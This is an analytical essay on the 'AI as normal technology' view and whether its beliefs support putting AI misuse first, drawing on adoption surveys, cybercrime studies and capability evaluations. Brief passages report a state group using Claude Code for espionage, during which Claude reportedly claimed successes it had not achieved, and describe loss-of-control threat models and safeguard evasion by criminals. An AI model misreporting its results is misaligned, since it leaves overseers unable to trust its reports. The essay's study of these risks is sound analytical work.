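# The normal-technology beliefs behind misuse-first AI strategy

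## The normal-technology view and the misuse-first strategy

The normal-technology view holds that artificial intelligence (AI) is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, which people and institutions can keep under control without drastic measures. Its fullest statement is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Some people who work on AI risk want to address deliberate misuse by humans before they address the possibility that AI systems escape human control, and they often share beliefs that Narayanan and Kapoor defend.

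The essay came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligence is imminent, and commentators soon contrasted the two. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in their September follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that the timing was a coincidence. They had written the essay for a symposium on AI and democratic freedoms. The essay's reception led them to rename their newsletter after it and start expanding it into a book, planned for 2027.

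### What the essay claims

Narayanan and Kapoor present their title, "AI as Normal Technology", as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool, and say people misjudge its effects on society when they picture it as a humanlike intelligence. They predict that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, and that people and organisations will keep most of the control even over systems far more advanced than today's. They regard this as the median outcome and attach no probability to it. Their prescription is that governments should treat AI as they treat other powerful technologies. Governments should focus on resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm, recover and adapt, and should mostly avoid trying to limit who can obtain powerful AI.

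Someone could accept one part of the view without the others, for example by agreeing with its description of the chatbots of 2025 but doubting its prediction. Following the whole prescription would also be risky for an official who is unsure of the prediction. "AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that some of its recommendations, such as encouraging open releases of models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control if one ever appeared.

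All this rests on a causal claim that Narayanan and Kapoor, in the guide, call the core of their thesis. Researchers improve AI methods, companies turn the methods into products, individuals and firms decide whether to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits slowly change in response. Benefits and harms arise at the later stages, when people deploy AI, so society has many points at which to intervene. The argument therefore does not depend on technical progress stalling. Interest in the essay rose when GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, disappointed many users. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that people should not adopt their view because of a weak release, or drop it if a breakthrough came the next day.

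They also call the claim a very weak one, close to a tautology for anyone who already shares it. If so, the claim that harm arises at deployment cannot by itself support the policy conclusion that ordinary measures will keep AI under control. That conclusion also depends on how fast harmful uses spread, whether defenders can keep up, and whether the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system.

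The word "normal" has misled some readers. "We're not AI skeptics", Narayanan said in a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, and he compared the coming change in cognitive work to what earlier industrial revolutions did to mechanical work. In the essay, he and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They also do not think the consequences are predictable. In the guide, they note that most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some users' mental health, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had thought imminent had not materialised. They say they do not know what might come after the world of advanced AI they describe, and they liken trying to find out to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

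Narayanan and Kapoor discuss terrorists, criminals and cyberattacks, but they leave out military AI because, they say, its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics call for a deeper analysis. The essay therefore offers neither reassurance nor a plan to readers whose fear of misuse centres on armies and autonomous weapons.

The superintelligence view, by contrast, holds that AI may become far more capable than humans and escape their control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that its proponents generally believe that if someone activates such a system before solving alignment (the problem of making AI pursue what people intend), nobody will ever be able to regain control of it or change its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the disagreement to a chain in which capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control. They want to stop very capable systems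 from gaining power. Proponents of the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can do this, so they try to make powerful systems safe.

### Four kinds of harm

Narayanan and Kapoor sort AI risks into accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They treat arms races as a cause of accidents, which leaves four distinct kinds of harm. Their essay gives an example of each.

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses AI to cause. For example, a fraudster might scan social media for personal details, pick targets, have a model write phishing emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords, and then exploit the accounts he has broken into. Only the fraudster intends harm. The model does what its makers built it to do, and it has no way to distinguish a persuasive marketing email from a persuasive fraudulent one.

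Misalignment occurs when an AI system acts against the intent of its developer or user, though no user meant harm. Suppose an owner tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The robot followed the command, but the command left out most of what the owner wanted.

An accident also happens without ill intent, but the system does not work as its designers intended. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, and its developers had not noticed that in testing it was therefore relying partly on diagnoses that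 physicians had already made.

Systemic risk is large, diffuse harm from the ordinary use of AI by people and organisations. For example, copywriters and translators have already lost a substantial number of jobs to AI without any criminal, disobedient machine or malfunction causing it. Narayanan and Kapoor also count growing inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power as systemic risks.

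Other writers define misalignment and misuse differently, which can change how a case is classified. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines misalignment as an AI system taking actions that it knows its developer did not intend, and classes harm that a system causes without realising it as a mistake. The shopping robot would then be misaligned only if it had some grasp that nobody wanted stolen goods. Narayanan and Kapoor require only a mismatch with intent, whether or not the system knows about it. DeepMind's definition of misuse is also narrower, because it requires the user to act against the developer's intent, so it would exclude a developer who builds a fraud tool for his own use. The broader definitions are better for comparing priorities because they depend on whether a person meant harm, which one can often establish without settling what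 a machine knows.

An older, cruder scheme divides AI risks into only misuse and accidents. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) objects that this scheme counts misalignment as an accident and neglects structural risks, which are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call systemic risks. The objection matters in practice because the scheme puts the loss of control over a highly capable system in the same category as a faulty hospital tool, and "misuse first" would mean only that malicious use takes priority over all other risks.

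No scheme puts every case in a single category. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides risks in much the same way, by who or what is primarily responsible, and adds that many real risks combine several causes. For example, a criminal might release an AI agent that then goes well beyond his orders. This would be misuse that leads to misalignment, and work to prevent it would count as work on both.

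### What a misuse-first strategy is

A misuse-first strategy gives the next unit of money, effort or political capital to preventing misuse before any other AI risk. A funder may already spend more in total on something else and still be misuse-first about the next million dollars. The means can also vary, so a government that restricts what models can do and one that protects power stations against hackers may both be putting misuse first.

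People easily confuse this strategy with the view that misuse is the most imminent risk. Misuse may well be the most imminent, since fraudsters can already use AI to write phishing emails. But the most imminent risk isn't necessarily the one to put first. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training have developed over decades against human fraudsters, and where firms already pay for them, more public spending may achieve little. And a risk that is ten years away may need work now if the remedy will take ten years to build.

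The other opinion is that misuse is the most severe risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the following five years. "Weapons and cyberattacks", the category for people who deliberately use AI as a weapon, was among the five rated most severe. The two highest ratings, both 3.49 out of 5, went to competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or states, and to dangerous capabilities. The dangerous capabilities category covers mass harm from misuse, misalignment or failure, so the ranking doesn't clearly show whether the panel considered misuse or loss of control more severe.

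The study is more useful for showing that a ranking of risks by severity doesn't show how much effort would reduce each one. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming the world continues as it is and once assuming it adopts pragmatic mitigations. They put the chance that competitive dynamics would lead to catastrophe, for instance more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if nothing changed. With mitigations, it was no longer above 10%. Environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, were not among the five most severe risks, yet both stayed above 10% after mitigation, as did weapons and cyberattacks.

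Even the second set of ratings is not enough to determine where the next dollar should go. Saeri and colleagues compared whole packages of measures without estimating their costs, and they warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They also cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. A strategist needs a different rule, based on how much harm additional spending would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that risk A carries 100 units of expected harm and another million dollars would remove 1 of them, while risk B carries 20 units and the same million would remove 2. The proportional rule gives A five times as much money as B, but the next million should go to B, and the choice should be reconsidered once further spending on B starts to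 prevent less harm.

A person can believe loss of control is the worst thing AI could cause and still be misuse-first, because she sees no useful way to spend money on preventing loss of control. Someone who thinks misuse is the gravest danger can fund alignment research because many others already work on misuse. Choosing a strategy means judging where additional effort would do the most good, which requires evidence about costs and remedies as well as dangers.

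### Five beliefs and a priority

People who favour a misuse-first strategy often hold five beliefs about AI:

1. **Slow diffusion.** The use of AI spreads through the economy and society over decades, because people, firms and laws change slowly.
2. **Gradual capability growth.** AI systems improve step by step, without a sudden leap that leaves society no time to react.
3. **Adaptable institutions.** Governments, companies and professions can adjust to AI with tools they already have, such as regulation, liability and computer security.
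4. **Doubt about autonomous AI.** Catastrophe caused by a system that pursues goals against human intent is a speculative danger.
5. **Marginal risk.** The danger of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is the risk it adds to what web search and earlier models already make possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on all five equally. On the second, they grant that AI methods may improve suddenly, and their case depends on what comes afterwards being slow. The fifth gets little attention in the 2025 essay, where they mention marginal risk only as an example of useful guidance to researchers. It comes from a February 2024 paper on open models that they wrote with Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho and Percy Liang, and that they now list among the foundational works of their framework. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*,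 from September 2026, they describe how new evidence has changed their views on AI safety.

*AI as Normal Technology* never calls its position misuse-first, and it ranks systemic risks above catastrophic ones. "Misuse-first" is a label for a strategy that the beliefs behind it are said to support. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers come to AI from long arguments with the environmental movement, pairs similar beliefs with a concern about misuse. It gives little credence to the idea that AI may soon act on its own motives, and stresses what governments, non-state actors and criminals could do with it.

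It is unclear how closely the beliefs depend on one another. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call the parts of a worldview a "tight bundle" whose elements reinforce one another. In the guide, they say that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that one can coherently accept either set without the other. The writer Derek Thompson, for example, agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks its dangers may justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their case on misuse rests on the offence-defence balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on society's ability to build resilience, and that it never rested on slow diffusion.

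The five beliefs might be related to a misuse-first strategy in one of four ways. They might entail it, so that nobody could hold all five and consistently put another risk first. They might make it more reasonable without settling the matter. The beliefs and the strategy might share a cause. A career in computer security, for example, could teach someone both to distrust accounts of AI systems with their own plans and to think of attackers first. Or the same people might tend to hold both views only because they read the same publications. Which relationship holds matters when one of the beliefs turns out to be false. If slow diffusion supports a misuse-first strategy, evidence of fast diffusion weakens the case for it. If the beliefs and the strategy only share a cause or a readership, a strategist can accept that diffusion is fast without changing how they spend their money.

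## Slow diffusion, and why attackers may not be slowed by it

The belief in slow diffusion is about how people use AI, so it is consistent with a company putting a better chatbot in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to take decades after that to change their work enough to transform the economy.

### From invention to diffusion

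*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, names four steps between a technical advance and its effects on society. Invention produces new AI methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which share the essay's title, illustrate the steps with programming. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with AI built in is the product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. At the last step, which the slides call adaptation, software might become extremely personalised.

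Each step has its own limits on speed, so a breakthrough in methods doesn't remove later obstacles such as safety testing. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They attribute this mainly to the difficulty of testing complex models for every situation that might arise, although simple techniques may also survive because they work nearly as well.

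Tacit knowledge also slows diffusion. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, such as how an insurance office handles an odd claim, so a model can't learn it from text. Developers have to discover it sector by sector, and for complex tasks sometimes firm by firm. Privacy rules and firms' reluctance to share sensitive data make it harder to transfer what developers learn between sectors or firms.

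The need to reorganise work may slow diffusion the most. Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical case is electrification, as analysed by the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did not show up in productivity statistics. Factories that electrified ran little more efficiently than before. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. This required new buildings, more autonomy for workers, and different hiring and training, all of which firms had to work out by experiment.

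Electrification is only one case, and it can't be used to predict how long AI will take, because AI needs no new buildings and runs on computers that most firms already own. It is better evidence that a technology can be in wide use long before it makes an economy much more productive. The 40-year figure also measures how long whole factories took to benefit, not how soon one person could use electricity for one task, and that difference matters a great deal for misuse.

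### How far AI has spread

Narayanan and Kapoor began with an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The survey's researchers estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it.

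More people use AI now. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a monitor that collects results from several surveys, puts US adoption for work or personal use at 62% in May 2026. Nearly 90% of users use AI every week, but only a quarter, or about 15% of the population surveyed, use it every day. Two surveys show use at work rising towards 50%, while a third shows it falling.

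Firms are further behind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. These percentages give a shop with three staff the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same Census survey, finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers. Of these firms, 57% used AI in only three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

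The Census figures seem to show AI use doubling in under a year, from about 9% of firms in the middle of 2025. Part of that increase comes from a change in the survey question. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, so the figures now include firms that use a chatbot only to write advertisements (Federal Reserve, 2026). Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the share of firms using AI had grown by 68% in the year before the change. That is rapid growth from a low base, so the level of use is only part of the evidence.

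Larger companies use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance had adopted it. Being large doesn't seem to stop a firm from adopting AI, but a firm that has adopted it may still be years from changing how it works.

Software is the hardest test for the belief that AI diffuses slowly, because programmers have taken up AI faster than any other profession. In his interview with Mounk, Narayanan said that AI already writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, perhaps slightly more slowly than before. He divides a programmer's job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the code and taking responsibility when it fails. He said that AI has shortened the writing, and that the other two parts have expanded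 to fill the time saved. If he is right, better code generation will help less and less until someone speeds up the deciding and the checking. However, the employment trend shows only that AI hasn't replaced programmers, and doesn't show how much more software they now produce.

Others see unusually fast adoption in the same record. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* argues that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts generative AI adoption at nearly 53% and says it reached mass adoption faster than the personal computer or the internet.

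Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these comparisons count users without measuring how intensively they use the technology. The August 2024 survey compared generative AI, which 40% of adults used within two years, with the personal computer, which 20% used within three. But a computer was expensive, so buying one was a serious commitment for a household, while anyone can try a chatbot once for free. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that almost a year after ChatGPT began to offer "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. They also object to a popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months because it compares the chatbot with social networks, which are of little use until a user's friends join, and with services that required an invitation or a subscription. They point out that a year later, ChatGPT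 had apparently grown only from 100 million users to 200 million.

That slowdown didn't last. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The point about intensity holds up better, since most users in 2026 still don't open the tools every day, but it supports a weaker conclusion than people often draw from it. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is "quite possible" that generative AI has spread more slowly than the personal computer, depending on the measure, and they have no data comparing hours of use that would settle the question. The figures so far fit a technology that individuals try very quickly and organisations adopt slowly. Executives in seven countries, surveyed between May and July 2026, expect organisations to keep adopting it slowly. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a net 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years.

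### From slow diffusion to slow misuse

It is tempting to extend this picture to crime and terrorism. If AI takes decades to change accounting, perhaps it will take decades to change fraud. Written out, the inference has three premises:

1. Organisations need years to adapt to AI, so its economic effects arrive slowly.
2. Attackers must adapt in the same way before AI helps them do harm.
3. Harm from misuse grows only as fast as the number of attackers who have adapted.

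Therefore misuse will grow slowly.

The adoption figures support the claim about organisations well. The inference fails at the claim that attackers must adapt in the same way, which Kapoor and Narayanan themselves reject. In their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that attackers can do harm without first going through "the slow process of organizational adoption". They therefore keep their argument about misuse separate from their argument about jobs.

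"AI as Normal Technology" is right to keep the two arguments apart, because its speed limits apply less to attackers than to institutions. A hospital can't use a tool that often fails, because the failures would harm patients and the hospital would be responsible. A fraudster who sends ten thousand messages can make money if a handful work, and the failures cost him almost nothing. Regulators can delay a medical device for years, but fraudsters don't seek their approval. A fraudster who works alone also has no departments to reorganise or colleagues to retrain. Only the need for tacit knowledge clearly limits him, since a chatbot may not teach him how to win a victim's trust or move stolen money without being caught.

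Narayanan and Kapoor use the guide's slogan, "deployment is not diffusion", to explain why access to a chatbot doesn't transform an economy. But access may be enough for an attacker who needs help with a single task. Surveys of ordinary users also suggest that people are adopting AI ahead of their employers. Allen reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, while the firms that had adopted AI employed about 32% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds workers using AI in 23% of firms, when only 18% had put it into a business function. The surveys used different questions, so these gaps are rough, but a lone attacker is in the same position as the individuals who use AI before their firms do.

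The claim that harm grows with the number of attackers is also doubtful. Adoption statistics are averages over millions of firms, so slow adoption is a reason to expect slow changes in productivity, which is also an average. But a few attackers can cause most of the harm from misuse. One capable group that breaks into a power company may do more damage than thousands of petty fraudsters, and it would not noticeably change the results of a survey of how many criminals use AI.

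None of this proves that misuse will grow quickly. An attacker who can skip organisational adoption may still find that AI helps him little, or that an older tool works just as well. How fast attackers have adopted AI is an empirical question.

### How quickly attackers have taken up AI

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), is the most detailed study of ordinary cybercriminals. They started with a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and picked out 97,895 threads related to AI, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to December 2025. They read 3,203 of these threads closely and later added a sample that runs to July 2026. The study covers the criminal underground but not states or serious organised crime.

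People acting alone with little skill had gained the least. They had access to the same chatbots as everyone else, and many were eager, but Hughes and colleagues found that most got little out of AI coding tools. Other criminals' existing scripts were easier to use. In 2026, newcomers were still complaining that the tools produced nothing useful without expertise. They also valued the company and standing they got from the forums, which a chatbot posing as a hacking instructor can't provide. A lack of skill held this group back, not institutional delay.

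The slow spread of AI does not hold back misuse when a product does the harmful thing by itself. By the spring of 2023, a forum seller was offering fake nude images of real women for a dollar each. Hughes and colleagues take such paid services as a sign that safeguards on mainstream models were working to some extent, because buyers still needed someone with the skill to get round them. In early 2026, the image generator Grok, which was built into the social network X, let users make sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions. Users made such images without their subjects' consent, and they didn't have to learn a trade or reorganise a business first. The outcry included calls to ban the platform.

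Criminal businesses resemble the firms in the Census survey more closely. Hughes and colleagues treat them as small start-ups, which must find customers, handle payments, keep servers running and deal with complaints. Unlike lawful start-ups, they also have to avoid the police, and they have no outside investors and poor information about what works. The researchers therefore expected new techniques to spread slowly, and mostly found that they had. Disruption was concentrated in trades that already ran on automation, such as filling websites with cheap text to earn advertising money, running fake social media accounts, and some romance scams. The researchers found almost no discussion of using AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to run the logistics of cybercrime, and no market on these forums for services that did this. More established operators may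 have been using agents quietly, but the researchers would have expected guides and sellers to appear by then.

From January 2026, they did see criminals take up Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for coding in large numbers. Lawful software companies were doing the same in the same months, so the underground moved about as quickly as the fastest-moving lawful industry. It also ran into similar trouble. Forum members announced finished AI-assisted projects and then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Prices for software services fell, and some participants were topping up their income from fraud with low-paid manual work.

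In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) studied where AI appears in the fraud business. They searched about 373,000 posts and comments from nine communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymity network Tor, for terms related to AI. Mentions rose from 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month after it, but made up only 0.30% of everything posted over the study's eight years. About 62% of them came from one hacking community, where members discuss technical tools. The first mention came 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the banking community, where fraudsters discuss carrying out their schemes, and 27 months after it in the money-laundering community.

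This looks like a small version of the diffusion chain, with toolmakers first and the rest of the trade well behind. The way the trade is organised helps to explain this, since 72% of the forum's users took part in only one stage of the business, and a fraud needs several. But at the far end of the chain, the banking community mentioned AI only three times in all and the laundering community only five, so a few talkative members could have changed the dates. Mentions also don't measure use, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a letter to a victim has no reason to tell a forum about it.

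Police figures include some crime that doesn't show up on the forums. Sundriyal and colleagues cite the FBI, which received more than 22,000 complaints of fraud involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million. They put losses from all cyber-enabled crime in the United States at $16.6 billion in 2024, so the reported AI fraud equals about 5% of the previous year's total. The true share could be larger or smaller, because victims may not realize that AI wrote the messages, or may blame AI for ordinary fraud. The figure also doesn't show how much criminals would have stolen without AI. But the complaints do show that criminals are already using AI, rather than waiting for it to diffuse further.

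States have more money and skill than either group, and the best-known case of a state using AI to attack came early. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, and judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, roughly seven months after it first released the tool. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making decisions at a few points. The attackers broke into a few of their targets.

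Hughes and colleagues see little new in the case. They note that Anthropic described the group as using AI to coordinate common open-source tools on a larger scale, and did not claim that it invented new techniques. They also cite a rebuttal arguing that such attempts often fail and that the reported efficiency gains may not have made much difference. Anthropic said that Claude sometimes reported successes it hadn't had, so the operators needed to check its work. The case is better evidence that attackers can adopt AI quickly than that they can do much damage with it. A state group was using a new commercial product within months, when most American firms were not using AI at all.

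States are organisations too, and chains of command, secrecy rules and the need to train staff slow them down. If an agency relies on a foreign company's model, that company can also watch what it does, as GTG-1002 discovered. Hughes and colleagues expect the most original attacks to come from state security services and some academic laboratories and security firms, but think even these will have trouble turning inventions into routine operations. However, a state can assign a small team to try something new without reforming the rest of the government, and an espionage campaign may need only one such team.

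These sources are all biased, but in different directions. Forums over-represent beginners and talkers, because criminals with a profitable method have good reason to keep it secret. Defenders report that attackers use AI in corporate and consumer fraud, but Hughes and colleagues say their data offer little insight into such fraud, and they suspect that more professional groups are behind it. AI companies and security vendors see some of those groups but seldom publish their data, and vendors have a commercial incentive to present a small experiment as a major threat. Taken together, the sources suggest that attackers took up AI within months wherever it helped with something they were already doing, and that by the middle of 2026 it had made most of them somewhat more productive without changing how criminal businesses work.

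That could change if products replace the criminal organisation. Hughes and colleagues describe a hypothetical extreme they call the Stand-Alone Complex, in which one person buys a "crime gang in a box" and AI agents do the work that now takes several specialists. The buyer would have no business to run, so the friction that slows criminal businesses today would protect potential victims much less.

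### What slow diffusion does to the ranking of risks

The belief in slow diffusion mainly weakens the case for fearing sudden economic upheaval. Narayanan told Mounk that if AI transformed the economy within a year or two, ordinary measures such as helping people learn new skills would be useless, because nothing could happen fast enough. If firms need decades to reorganise, governments have time to use those measures, and a strategist can reasonably spend less on preparing for mass unemployment next year. But slow change can still be large, and the belief gives no reason to expect its eventual effects on inequality or the concentration of power to be mild.

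The belief that AI spreads slowly gives weak reasons both to lower and to raise an estimate of the danger from misuse. Criminal businesses and states face some of the delays that slow lawful organisations, so AI is less likely to transform organised crime overnight than a laboratory demonstration might suggest. But the hospitals, schools and small firms that attackers target must also adopt new protections, and most of them are slow to do so. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Until someone does, a strategist who becomes convinced that AI spreads slowly has little reason to change her estimate of the danger.

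Misuse may still move up her list because economic upheaval has moved down. If she had planned to spend her next million dollars preparing for a sudden collapse in employment, she now has a reason to spend it elsewhere. Whether she should spend it on preventing misuse depends on how much it would accomplish there, which she can't learn from the speed of diffusion.

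## Gradual capability gains and the warning they give

How quickly people adopt AI is a separate question from how quickly AI improves. Many who prioritize misuse believe that AI improves gradually, by which they may mean any of three things. The first is that AI methods improve gradually, so each generation of models is only somewhat better than the last. The second is that AI's effects on society arrive gradually, even if the technology itself improves suddenly. The third is that each dangerous capability develops gradually, so several models can almost break into a power company before one can.

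Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A breakthrough might greatly improve every model within a month, but hospitals might take ten years to use it. Progress might also be steady on average while one skill goes from useless to useful between two releases.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on AI's effects arriving smoothly, and they say it would hold even if progress in methods could speed up without limit. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also gives reasons to doubt that progress will speed up this way. Researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. The cost of computing power has held the field back before.

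The essay contains no separate argument that each dangerous capability will arrive gradually. A misuse-first strategy depends on that claim more than on the others, because an attacker may need only one capability.

### The case against a single threshold

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AGI is not a milestone* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. OpenAI had just released its o3 model, and some well-known commentators were calling it a kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means an AI system that matches or outperforms people at a wide range of tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that nothing in particular follows when a company announces that it has built AGI.

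Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it affected the war at once. They expect AGI to have neither property. OpenAI's 2018 definition required systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but this depends on how society uses AI as well as on the system. An AI can't outdo medical researchers unless people let it run experiments on patients. Other definitions refer to a system's inner workings, which are very hard to observe, or to test scores, which a system can achieve without being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much-improved o3 that always finds the right web page and runs whatever code it needs. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine, and it might satisfy some definitions of AGI, but it still couldn't learn a new skill from experience without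 retraining.

On immediate impact, they repeat that diffusion takes decades and distinguish capability from power. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, while power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on the access and authority people give it. A more capable model is therefore not automatically more powerful.

This is a good argument against expecting the whole economy to change on the day a model passes some general test, but it is much weaker against the idea that narrower thresholds matter. A criminal who wants to break into a network doesn't care whether his model counts as AGI, and he may give it all the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept that narrower thresholds matter. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents on benchmarks,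 into an early warning system. It would identify when agents had crossed capability thresholds for transformative effects in particular domains. They think crossing such a threshold is necessary for those effects but not always sufficient.

### How a steady trend can hide a sudden success

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch calculates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The trend has been fairly steady since then, rising 14 points a year from September 2024 according to Epoch's September 2026 figures. Someone looking only at this index could reasonably conclude that AI improves quickly but without surprises.

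Progress on a single dangerous task can look less gradual. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a later version did so in 6 of 10.

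Part of the contrast comes from comparing an average number of steps with a number of completed attacks. But an attack that stalls halfway may be worth nothing to the attacker, so completed attacks matter more for estimating harm, and they can rise suddenly even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance *p* of getting through each step and must get through all 32. Its chance of finishing is then *p* multiplied by itself 32 times:

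| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |

An improvement of eight percentage points at each step turns an attack that almost always fails into one that works about half the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model may recover from a mistake, so these figures don't describe Claude. But they show why a long attack can become practical without a sudden leap in the model's general ability.

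Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 45% could easily succeed three times in one set of ten and six times in another, so the change from April to May is weak evidence of improvement. It matters more that any model finished at all, two months after the release of one that got halfway on average.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* offers another explanation for sharp rises on particular tests. Once researchers realise that current techniques can make headway on a new test, they concentrate on it, and scores rise quickly while overall progress remains ordinary. This suggests that a leap on one test needn't mean a leap in general intelligence, which is some reassurance for someone worried about misuse. But if developers concentrate in the same way on a skill that attackers want, that skill could improve much faster than the index.

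Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps was a warning to anyone who counted steps. An observer who counted only completed attacks would have had less reason to expect the change. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation for the magazine Asterisk, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra pressed Narayanan on early warnings. He said that if none comes, the most likely reason is that people weren't making enough of the right measurements. The simulated attack supports him on the value of measurement, but it also shows that the right measurement may give only a couple of months' notice.

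### Recursive self-improvement

Narayanan and Kapoor name recursive self-improvement as one development that could take AI outside their framework. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. Narayanan argued in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the normal-technology framework is correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. He said that he takes the possibility seriously without losing sleep over it, and that no achievement in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

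The exception for self-improvement is more prominent in the keynote than it was in 2025. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI research would probably continue to become more automated gradually. In "AGI is not a milestone", they accepted that self-improvement might cause "some discontinuities in impact" even if wider diffusion stayed slow, and they called for early warning systems. The guide maintains that their thesis holds even if AI begins to improve itself, but concedes in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it does.

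They doubt this mainly because AI can't remove certain obstacles by redesigning itself. It may need chips, money, and data from the real world, and people supply that data at their own pace.

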